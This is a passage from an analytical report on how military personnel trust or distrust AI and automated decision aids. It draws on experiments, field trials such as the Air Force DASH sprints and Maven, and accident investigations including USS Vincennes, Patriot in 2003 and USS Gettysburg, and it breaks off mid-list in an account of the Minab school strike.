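The public and the cadets did differ sharply on one item on the scale, which asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. Belief about accuracy may be more relevant to reliance than general enthusiasm, which was higher among the cadets.

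### Why the results diverge

Some of these findings are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. *Black Box Warfare* compares approval of an AI's information with approval of an officer's. Holbrook and colleagues compare people's accuracy before and after advice. Soldiers could prefer an officer's information to an AI's and still accept far too much of both.

In the West Point experiment, cadets switched about as often for the AI as for the human analyst (6.5 and 6.1 per cent), which suggests they were not especially inclined to defer to machines or to dislike them. Wrong advice from the AI still misled some of them. In Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, advice labelled as an AI's changed people's choices while advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect, the reverse of the Israeli result. That game was about cooperation, so people may welcome an AI's advice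 about a partner but want a human's when lives are at stake. No experiment has tested this by varying the stakes while keeping the task the same.

Participants in the aircraft task answered before they saw any advice, and people are often reluctant to change an answer they have already given. This reluctance would look like algorithm aversion even if participants would have resisted a colleague's advice just as firmly. Operators who see a recommendation first have no earlier answer to defend, so studies that begin with an independent judgement may underestimate how much these operators would defer.

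People tend to defer more to an aid when the task is harder. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and the uncertainty in Holbrook and colleagues' task may help explain why so many people reversed their decisions. Deferring is reasonable when the aid is good and the operator has little other information, but it leaves the operator with no protection when the aid is bad. The cadets' low error rate comes only from the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft for themselves.

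The two tasks also offer different options. In the aircraft task, rejecting "enemy" means answering "friend", and either answer can be a serious mistake. In the strike task, a participant can refuse to strike, which will often seem safer. The comment under Schneier's post reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, approval rates partly reflect willingness to use force, which makes them a poor measure of trust in either the AI or the officer. Random assignment of sources keeps this willingness from creating a false gap between the two.

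These experiments do not settle whether bias or aversion dominates among soldiers. The Israeli experiments are the best evidence that serving personnel can be more reluctant to act on information from an AI than from a person. The claim that aversion far outweighs bias among cadets relies on miscounted trials, and the strongest evidence of deference to wrong advice about killing does not come from soldiers.

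Even a strong aversion would not guarantee restraint in war. Operators may face a long queue of targets, and in reported uses of Israel's Lavender system they spent only seconds on each. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. Soldiers who rejected half of the AI's targets would still approve 100 in four days, as many as the traditional process finds in a year.

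## Exercises and field trials of military decision aids

Unlike survey participants, a military staff has to turn advice into a plan that aircraft can fly. In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI software for this work in three two-week experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The operators included *battle managers*, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

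In the second experiment, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, six companies and one military team watched crews work without help, then wrote software to assist them. In the final demonstrations, the organisers compared people using the software with people working without it, measuring their speed and the number and quality of their options.

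Each experiment covered a different step in planning an attack. The figures in the table come from that release, Aerospace America, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026).

| | Task for the software | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Work out which actions against a threat are possible, permissible and desirable | Decisions seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
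| DASH-2 | Match weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | "On par" with people |
| DASH-3 | Build whole plans, including routes, fuel and supporting forces | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% of plans viable for the best software, 48% for people |

### Fast plans and slow checks

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the experiments, said that people in DASH-2 produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense compared plans produced per unit of time and calculated a 400-fold advantage for the software. Comparing only the time to finish gives 120-fold, and Collins (2026) quotes an early Air Force figure of 16-fold in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. All three figures measure how fast the machine makes recommendations, not how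 soon a crew can safely act on one.

Two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a crew would need 50 minutes to read 300 options, about three times as long as people took to write three plans of their own. According to Collins, the systems also ranked their recommendations, so a crew could read just the first few. The Air Force's published totals do not show how often the top-ranked options were sound, which would matter most in that case.

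Some options were unsound. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A battle manager who knows the weapon and checks the forecast can catch this error, but one who skims the list may miss it because the plan looks normal. The Department of War says that in one case, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, a list of 300 options would still contain 30 invalid ones.

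### What the DASH-3 figures leave out

American, British and Canadian operators took part in DASH-3 in September 2025, working on problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the effort, said that the software needed less than a minute and was up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods. Those methods took 19 minutes, and a 90 per cent cut would leave almost two minutes, so his figures may describe different products or different stages of the work.

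The quality figures compare the best product with people in general. Because that product was the best from seven development teams, its score is also partly due to luck. If every tool were right 85 per cent of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would score about 93 per cent on average. Henley doesn't report the other teams' scores or the number of plans. Luck on this scale can't explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but it could make an ordinary product look outstanding to a buyer.

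The conditions probably explain more of the gap. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund says the organisers deliberately took operators beyond their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations but had to plan for other domains too, and one participant with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data and had to absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand. The 48 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well experienced staff plan the operations they know.

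These problems were also new to the software, but the company with the best score had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its tool could use them. The time given for the software presumably excludes this preparation, which someone would have to repeat in a war whenever the data changed.

Henley does not say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Nobody flew the plans, so their viability was a matter of opinion, and a judge who expects software to be thorough may excuse a gap that would count against a human planner. Weather is a particular concern because of the errors in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. If the judges also paid less attention to weather, the high score in DASH-3 would not show that developers had fixed the earlier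 fault.

Ohlund's 97 per cent seems to apply to the software's plans before anyone corrected them. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an operator who was sceptical at first, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and said that it gave her crew a starting point. This increased her trust in the software, but Henley reports no deliberately planted errors, so it is unknown how many bad plans the operators would have caught.

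Whether a crew improves on such software depends heavily on how good its own plans are. Suppose a crew rejects half of the software's bad plans and replaces every plan it rejects with one of its own. If 97 per cent of the software's plans and 48 per cent of the crew's are viable, the crew does more harm than good once it rejects more than about 1.4 per cent of the good plans. If 90 per cent of the crew's plans are viable, as they might be on familiar problems, that threshold rises to nearly 14 per cent. An experiment that gives people problems beyond their training therefore makes human review look less useful than it may be in normal work.

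Later experiments have not filled these gaps. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a larger Air Force trial in May 2026 that combined the three steps. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time with the software, but the team had also had a week's practice. The operators also served as evaluators and suggested changes to developers sitting directly behind them, which helps improve the software but makes the evaluation less independent.

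In July, Ohlund told reporters that analysis of the May data was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). Another DASH experiment recorded runs with and without the companies' software, which is the right comparison, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no performance figures from it.

### Twenty people against two thousand

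The US Army's best-known claim about a targeting aid concerns staff numbers. The Maven Smart System, which US forces later used in the war with Iran, collects images and other sensor data and uses algorithms to highlight possible targets for analysts to review. It then passes each proposed target to the people who must approve a strike and to the unit that will fire. The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers practised the whole process from finding a target to firing at it, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds at practice targets.

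Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps, using roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the US targeting cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 people.

If both counts cover the same kinds of work, this is a hundredfold reduction in staff. But "performance" appears to mean how efficiently each cell processed targets, and Probasco does not compare how many wrong targets each one chose. The Iraq cell faced an enemy trying to hide among civilians, while the corps fired at practice targets. Satellites and communications had also improved in the two decades between them, so Maven was not the only difference.

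At least 21 software and AI companies helped to develop the system, and it is also unclear how much of their work, or of the work of analysts outside the cell, the figure of 20 leaves out. A direct test would give the same targets to two cells of the same size, one with Maven and one without, and measure both errors and time.

Probasco wanted to explain how the Army built the system, so she did not need to run such a test. Her team attended one development exercise and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on Maven. These people knew the system well but also had reasons to view it favorably. However, the corps's deputy commander, Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, gives Maven a "C" in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

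Soldiers did notice that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Lee and See think operators need this kind of specific knowledge to rely on a machine appropriately. However, the soldiers had developers on hand, and an anecdote about a fault they noticed cannot show how many others they missed.

Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, or 36 seconds from each of two people if both had to review it. Some decisions take far longer. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* presents the corps's ability to complete its review of a sensitive target within two hours as an achievement. The same article describes a "1,000 decisions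 an hour" exercise in June 2023 as a check that the corps's data were ready, so the exercise's name is not evidence that anyone reached that rate.

### Delegating to a medic with the same priorities

Some decisions have no right answer against which to check an aid. A medic with time to treat only one of two casualties may have to choose between an attacker and the attacker's victim. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment to test whether people delegate such choices more readily to a decision-maker that shares their priorities. DARPA (2022) planned two years of work on triage in small units and 18 months on mass casualties, although the second phase has since expanded to include cyber defence.

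To align an AI with a medic, researchers first have to measure the medic's priorities. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents scenarios in which each answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute, such as aversion to risk. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the DARPA contractor Kitware describes software in which a language model scores how strongly each option reflects such attributes, and a formula picks the option closest to the medic's own score. If a medic scored 0.2 for favouring their own unit and the options scored 0.1 and 0.8, the software would choose the first.

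*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, describes a study of 64 US military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. Participants completed an assessment of their priorities, then saw decisions by AI systems that matched those priorities to different degrees. They trusted the better-matched systems more, but the correlation was only 0.22 or 0.23, so the match accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

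When participants had to delegate to either an aligned AI or an unaligned baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Kitware had named the same figure as the programme's goal, up from 60 per cent. A forced choice shows which AI people prefer, but not whether they would delegate if they could make the decision themselves. Two of the researchers worked for Kitware, so an independent replication would be useful.

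It is also unclear whether more delegation would be an improvement. People who delegate to an AI because it shares their priorities may over-rely on it for questions that do have a right answer, such as how much blood a casualty has lost, even though shared priorities don't make it more accurate. These trials can't detect this because the researchers chose scenarios with no wrong answers. A stronger test would include some clear medical mistakes and record whether medics catch fewer of them when the AI shares their values.

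British medics took part in related trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes how researchers measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, which had been either aligned or misaligned with them.

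Because the medics did not know that AI was involved, their opinions of AI could not affect their answers, so the trial can isolate the effect of shared priorities. But the trial cannot show whether medics would delegate to a system they knew was a machine. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* approved fewer strikes when they knew the information came from an AI, and medics might show a similar reluctance. Dstl's March 2026 account gives no results, and none appear to have come out since.

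### A machine that takes the controls

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) pulls a fighter aircraft out of a dive without the pilot's help, because a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot follow advice. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and takes control if a crash is imminent. The US Air Force put the system into routine service in 2014 on the F-16, for which ground collisions had been the leading cause of losses.

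The F-16's older system could only warn the pilot. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that its warnings usually came late or at very low altitude, and that it also gave nuisance alarms and false commands to pull up. A pilot could ignore those, but a false activation of Auto-GCAS would take control of the aircraft in the middle of a manoeuvre.

Real emergencies are so rare that even occasional false activations could outnumber the true ones, just as false "hostile" labels do when few contacts are hostile. Pilots would then have good reason to switch the system off. The designers therefore made it wait until almost the last moment when recovery is still possible. By then, a conscious pilot who has seen the ground will nearly always have pulled up already, so the system rarely intervenes needlessly.

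The record of Auto-GCAS saves is stronger evidence than anything from DASH or Maven. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes what was then considered the fourth confirmed save. Popular Science reports two later cases over Nevada, about six months apart, in which pilots blacked out under high acceleration and the software recovered the aircraft. There was no comparison group, but none is needed because an unconscious pilot in a diving jet would probably have crashed without the software. By contrast, a battle manager who rejects a plan will seldom learn whether it would have worked.

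The War Zone mentions a pilot in earlier DARPA tests who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Test pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS depended partly on the absence of nuisance activations. Niedober, Masequesmay and colleagues (2014) attribute the system's success to its technical solutions and to close agreement between the engineers and the test pilots. They also suggest that the way it was designed and tested helped pilots calibrate their trust.

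Test pilots are an unusual group because they had inside knowledge of the system. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore began interviewing Air Force F-16 pilots about their trust in it for a multi-year study, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Such interviews can reveal effects that a count of saves misses, such as needless interventions that annoyed pilots but did no damage. They are less likely to show whether pilots take more risks near the ground because they expect the system to save them, since few would readily admit it. Comparing flight recordings from before and after the system's introduction would be a better test of this.

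## Accident investigations in air defence, aviation and shipping

Warships and airliners record much of what their sensors detect, so after an accident investigators can compare what an aid displayed with what its operators thought it displayed. In one of the best-documented military cases, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

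### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Just over seven minutes passed between the ship's first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible air threat for about four of those minutes. The aircraft was heading towards his ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings.

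| | What the tapes show | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent, shortly before firing |
| Transponder signal | Mode III only, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, because Aegis could not identify types | An F-14 |

The Mode II signal came from a separate console, which the sailor using it had pointed at Bandar Abbas. The console did not follow a departing aircraft unless he adjusted it by hand, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that identification in Aegis.

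The reported descent is harder to explain. The petty officer who kept announcing the descent had a console that should have shown the aircraft climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is convinced an attack is coming misperceives information to fit that belief. The officer advising Rogers on air threats also had the correct altitude in front of him but did not look at it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers relied on this officer and watched the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time.

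Rogers did weigh some contrary evidence. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, and his adviser urged him to, but he waited because it was giving off no fighter radar signals. He fired at about nine miles.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. The tapes support the claim that it was climbing, but the Navy's investigation contradicts the rest. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify aircraft types. Regional directives required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner had a hostile label before anyone mentioned an F-14.

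The Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the system had not made a correct identification for the crew to reject. The case resembles weak automation bias, since the officers did not look at the contrary evidence available to them, but they were relying more on colleagues' reports than on an automated aid.

A later account, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, shifts some of the blame back to the Aegis system. In this account, Rogers asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. That information was accurate for a US Navy jet, to which Aegis had reassigned 4474 after the airliner was given the number that another ship, USS Sides, was using for it. This may not explain all the reports of a descent, since the petty officer's own console should still have shown the airliner climbing unless he too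 was reading the jet's data.

The captain of the Sides had judged the aircraft to be an airliner, because his radar showed it climbing gradually and it gave off no signals typical of an F-14. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis ship, whose display he could not see, had a better picture than he did. The Aegis ship's crew therefore went without the best independent check available.

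### Patriot batteries in 2003

The automated tracking on the Vincennes was right, but the US Army's Patriot air-defence system misidentified friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew were killed. In a third incident, a US fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

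Kahn and colleagues trace the Patriot crews' acceptance of these errors to Army policy. Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training emphasised rote drills, and the system had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved the engagement. Requiring human approval did not prevent these commission errors.

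In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found a chain of human and machine failures, and judged the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software to be badly suited to the mission. Better-trained operators might have questioned the classification, but they would have had only about a minute to do so, using displays the board criticised.

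The Navy uses Aegis differently, although both systems can identify a target and fire without human input. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each contact, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment that interrogates transponders may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations with much the same technology can build either automation bias or a preference for human judgement into their procedures.

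The comparison is suggestive, but it covers two services, a handful of accidents 15 years apart and different threats. A battery defending against ballistic missiles has less time to investigate a contact than a ship usually has with an aircraft. Without accident rates, the comparison also cannot show which approach is safer. The Navy manual also encourages less scepticism than it first appears to. If time is short and no correct transponder reply arrives, crews "must assume that the contact is an enemy". This treats missing information as advice, as with the soldiers' identification aids.

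### USS Gettysburg and its own aircraft

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces.

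Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the Navy's 152-page investigation. Two systems for distinguishing friends from enemies had been failing for weeks: the equipment that interrogates transponders, and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The display tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators attributed the shooting partly to an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

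A hidden fault of this kind greatly changes what a missing reply means. In a hypothetical example, 18 friendly aircraft and two missiles approach a ship. If 98 per cent of the friendly aircraft show up as friendly, a contact that doesn't is a missile about 85 per cent of the time. If a fault means that only half of them show up as friendly, that chance falls to about 18 per cent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still act as if the chance were about 85 per cent. If the crew also believes that every friendly aircraft has landed, each remaining contact will look hostile whatever the equipment shows.

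The battle watch captain then gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, even after a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." This delay had little to do with the identification equipment. Limited joint practice probably contributed. The Gettysburg and the Truman had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and an official in the group complained that they had never had a chance to learn from working together.

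U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short account, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to a lack of integrated training, forceful backup and cohesion, and leaves out the equipment. All three may have contributed, but a reader of that summary alone would recommend more training and no changes to the transponder equipment. The fleet commander was more candid when he signed the full investigation, admitting that he had not properly assessed the combined risk from the state of the equipment and the group's proficiency.

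### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

Early reports can be wrong about which weapon was involved. On 1 March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake, and many people took this to mean missiles fired from the ground. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles.

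Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in September that the US Congressional Research Service also lists the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. This supports the classification but does not show what the shooter saw. Pilots and ground crews use different displays and check targets differently, so the case is not yet evidence for or against automation bias. The crash of a US F-16 into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December is not yet evidence either way. Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire brought the aircraft down.

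### Not knowing what the automation is doing

Air-defence crews knew they were using an identification system, whereas Boeing had barely told airlines about the software involved in two 737 MAX crashes. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down automatically when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots received contradictory warnings. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 paper by Lt. Col. Shannon Beers, who argues that Boeing kept MCAS out of the flight manuals to avoid the cost of simulator training.

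The day before the first crash, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moved the tail surface. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that pilots on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, responded in ways that did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard assessment. It did not conclude from the safe landing that the later crews should have coped too.

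Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, but the NTSB found that these tests did not simulate the failed sensor that could cause one, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Experiments that seed errors by falsifying only an aid's label have the same weakness, because they leave out the other effects of a real fault.

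The pilots in these crashes had to work out which machine was moving the controls, and why, while they struggled to keep the aircraft in the air. The four outcomes of advice don't cover this situation, because MCAS gave no advice. The pilots neither followed a recommendation nor missed a problem because an aid gave no warning. Human-factors researchers use the term *mode confusion* for cases where an operator is mistaken about what the automation is doing or which setting it is in.

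On 21 August 2017, the helmsman of the destroyer USS John S. McCain was struggling to manage both course and speed near Singapore, so the captain ordered the crew to move engine control to a neighbouring console. While doing this on touchscreens, the crew unintentionally moved steering control as well. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although the rudder was working and was being controlled from another console.

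Transferring steering control had also centred the rudder, and the ship began to turn left. When the crew tried to slow down, a sailor reduced power on only one of the two propellers, because the screen was set to control them separately. This tightened the turn, and the ship crossed in front of the tanker Alnic MC. They collided about three minutes after the helmsman reported the problem, and ten sailors died.

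The crew could in principle have seen from the displays which console had the steering, but the ship was in a backup mode that let one console take control without the other's agreement. In its 2019 report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy later decided to return its destroyers to physical throttles, which let a sailor see and feel whether both engines have the same setting.

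### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives a general account of such cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, even when the operator had little real control over what went wrong.

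One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall. Kahn and colleagues describe how people later wondered how the pilots could fail to recognise a stall while the computer was calling out "stall". This was partly because so many alarms sounded that the crew had great difficulty working out what was happening. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the data, and it could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. "Pilot error" is an accurate but incomplete explanation, and it gives designers no reason to change the warning.

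The Vincennes case fits Elish's argument only in part, because much of what happened was attributed to the crew but they received no official punishment. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaked findings that blame had fallen on the people operating Aegis. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned no discipline, said that the mistakes did not come from negligence, and placed heavy responsibility on Iran. Another copy of the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that the Secretary of Defense withdrew an administrative censure.

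The Pentagon also planned to change the displays, although it had just concluded that they had not failed. Crowe held that Aegis had "performed as designed", but recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A system can meet its specification and still make it easy for operators to err, so checking whether it malfunctioned is not enough to judge its design.

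A flaw in the equipment does not always excuse the operator. The adviser on the Vincennes could have caught his mistake by glancing at his console. Investigators should consider whether other people with the same training and equipment would probably have made the same mistake. Three 737 MAX crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, which points towards the design and the training. No such comparison exists for the Vincennes because only one crew was involved, although investigators could have put other crews through the same seven minutes in a simulator.

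A finding of "operator error" is most misleading when it ends an investigation, because it tends to lead to retraining or replacing the operator while leaving the equipment unchanged. Distinguishing the operator's errors from faulty equipment or other people's mistakes also matters in reports on targeting, including those on the strike at Minab, where an operator may have approved a target using data that somebody else had failed to update.

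### Hindsight and the uses that nobody investigates

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975. He gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them an outcome. Those told an outcome judged it more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

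Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship, although Flight 655's rising altitude seems decisive to a reader who knows it was an airliner. The aircraft had also taken off 27 minutes later than any scheduled flight, from an airfield that had launched fighters against US forces in April. Crowe's reconstruction helps correct for hindsight, but he was a senior officer defending his own service's decision, so it needs the same scrutiny as the criticism.

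Recordings reduce hindsight bias by showing what was on each display and when, but they are seldom complete. Fogarty's team could recover the radar data, but not what Rogers and his air-warfare adviser had selected on their own consoles. The team had to rely on memory for those selections, and several witnesses' accounts had already conflicted with the tapes. Pilots in a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues also "remembered" signs of a fire that had never appeared.

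General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal" to Rogers's decision. Crowe, who had the same evidence, thought it unlikely to have determined the decision. No further study of this one event could prove either of them right, because even a perfect recording cannot show what Rogers would have done without the false report.

Accident reports also don't show how often crews used the same aid in the same way and nothing went wrong. Suppose crews skip an altitude check on 95 per cent of ordinary watches. Even if skipping it had no effect, there would be a 60 per cent chance that investigators studying ten accidents would find it skipped in all ten. That finding would therefore be weak evidence that skipping the check is dangerous. When a crew doubts a false label and holds fire, there is usually no investigation, so its success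 is missing from the record too.

The Defense Science Board supplied some of the figures needed to calculate how often Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, with some 60 Patriot units deployed, so there were potentially millions of occasions when a battery could observe a friendly aircraft. Two of these ended in a shootdown. The batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so on these figures two of 11 engagements, or about 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A commander planning flights past Patriot batteries needs to know the risk per sortie, which was tiny, but an operator about to approve an engagement needs to know the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft. That share is high enough to justify checking the target again if there is time.

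## Reports on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

No recordings comparable to the Vincennes's data tapes are public for AI-assisted targeting in Gaza or Iran, where most of the evidence comes from unnamed soldiers and officials who spoke to journalists. Their accounts often blame over-reliance on AI, a phrase that can cover four different causes of a wrong strike:

- *Individual automation bias*: a reviewer could have found evidence against the target, but followed the aid or its silence instead.
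- *Orders and procedures*: commanders told reviewers not to look for such evidence, or never required them to.
- *Time and staffing*: reviewers were supposed to look, but there were too few of them or they had too little time.
- *Bad data*: the record in front of the reviewers was wrong, so reading it carefully would have led to the same decision.

A strike can have more than one of these causes. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would help with the first cause but do little about the other three.

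### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system for identifying suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. They said that personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each suspect before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

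The officers put Lavender's error rate at roughly 10 per cent, based on a manual check of several hundred of its selections. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of personnel acting as a "rubber stamp" despite these errors. The 10 per cent covers only people wrongly marked as members of an armed group, so it excludes relatives and neighbours who died alongside a correctly identified militant.

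The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and to weigh the expected civilian harm. Officers could have approved targets in 20 seconds despite these rules, but the military has not published review logs that would show how often this happened.

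If the officers' account is accurate, commanders' rules explain more of the outcome than deference to a machine does. The officers said there was general permission to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them, and that commanders had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A reviewer who followed these rules would still have approved as a target a man who merely shared a militant's name, because confirming that he was male would not reveal the mistake. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, this would be wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

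According to this account, commanders had decided that longer reviews were unnecessary, although the short reviews could also suggest a lack of time or staff. Bad data may have caused some of Lavender's errors. Individual automation bias is harder to establish, because that would require cases in which officers approved a target despite having the time, authority and evidence to reject it.

### How a school stayed on the target list

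On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon inquiry described its findings to Bloomberg in September. The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times relay their account, which gives the following sequence:

1. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. US databases still listed the site as military, although the school had its own walls, entrances and playground.
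2. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
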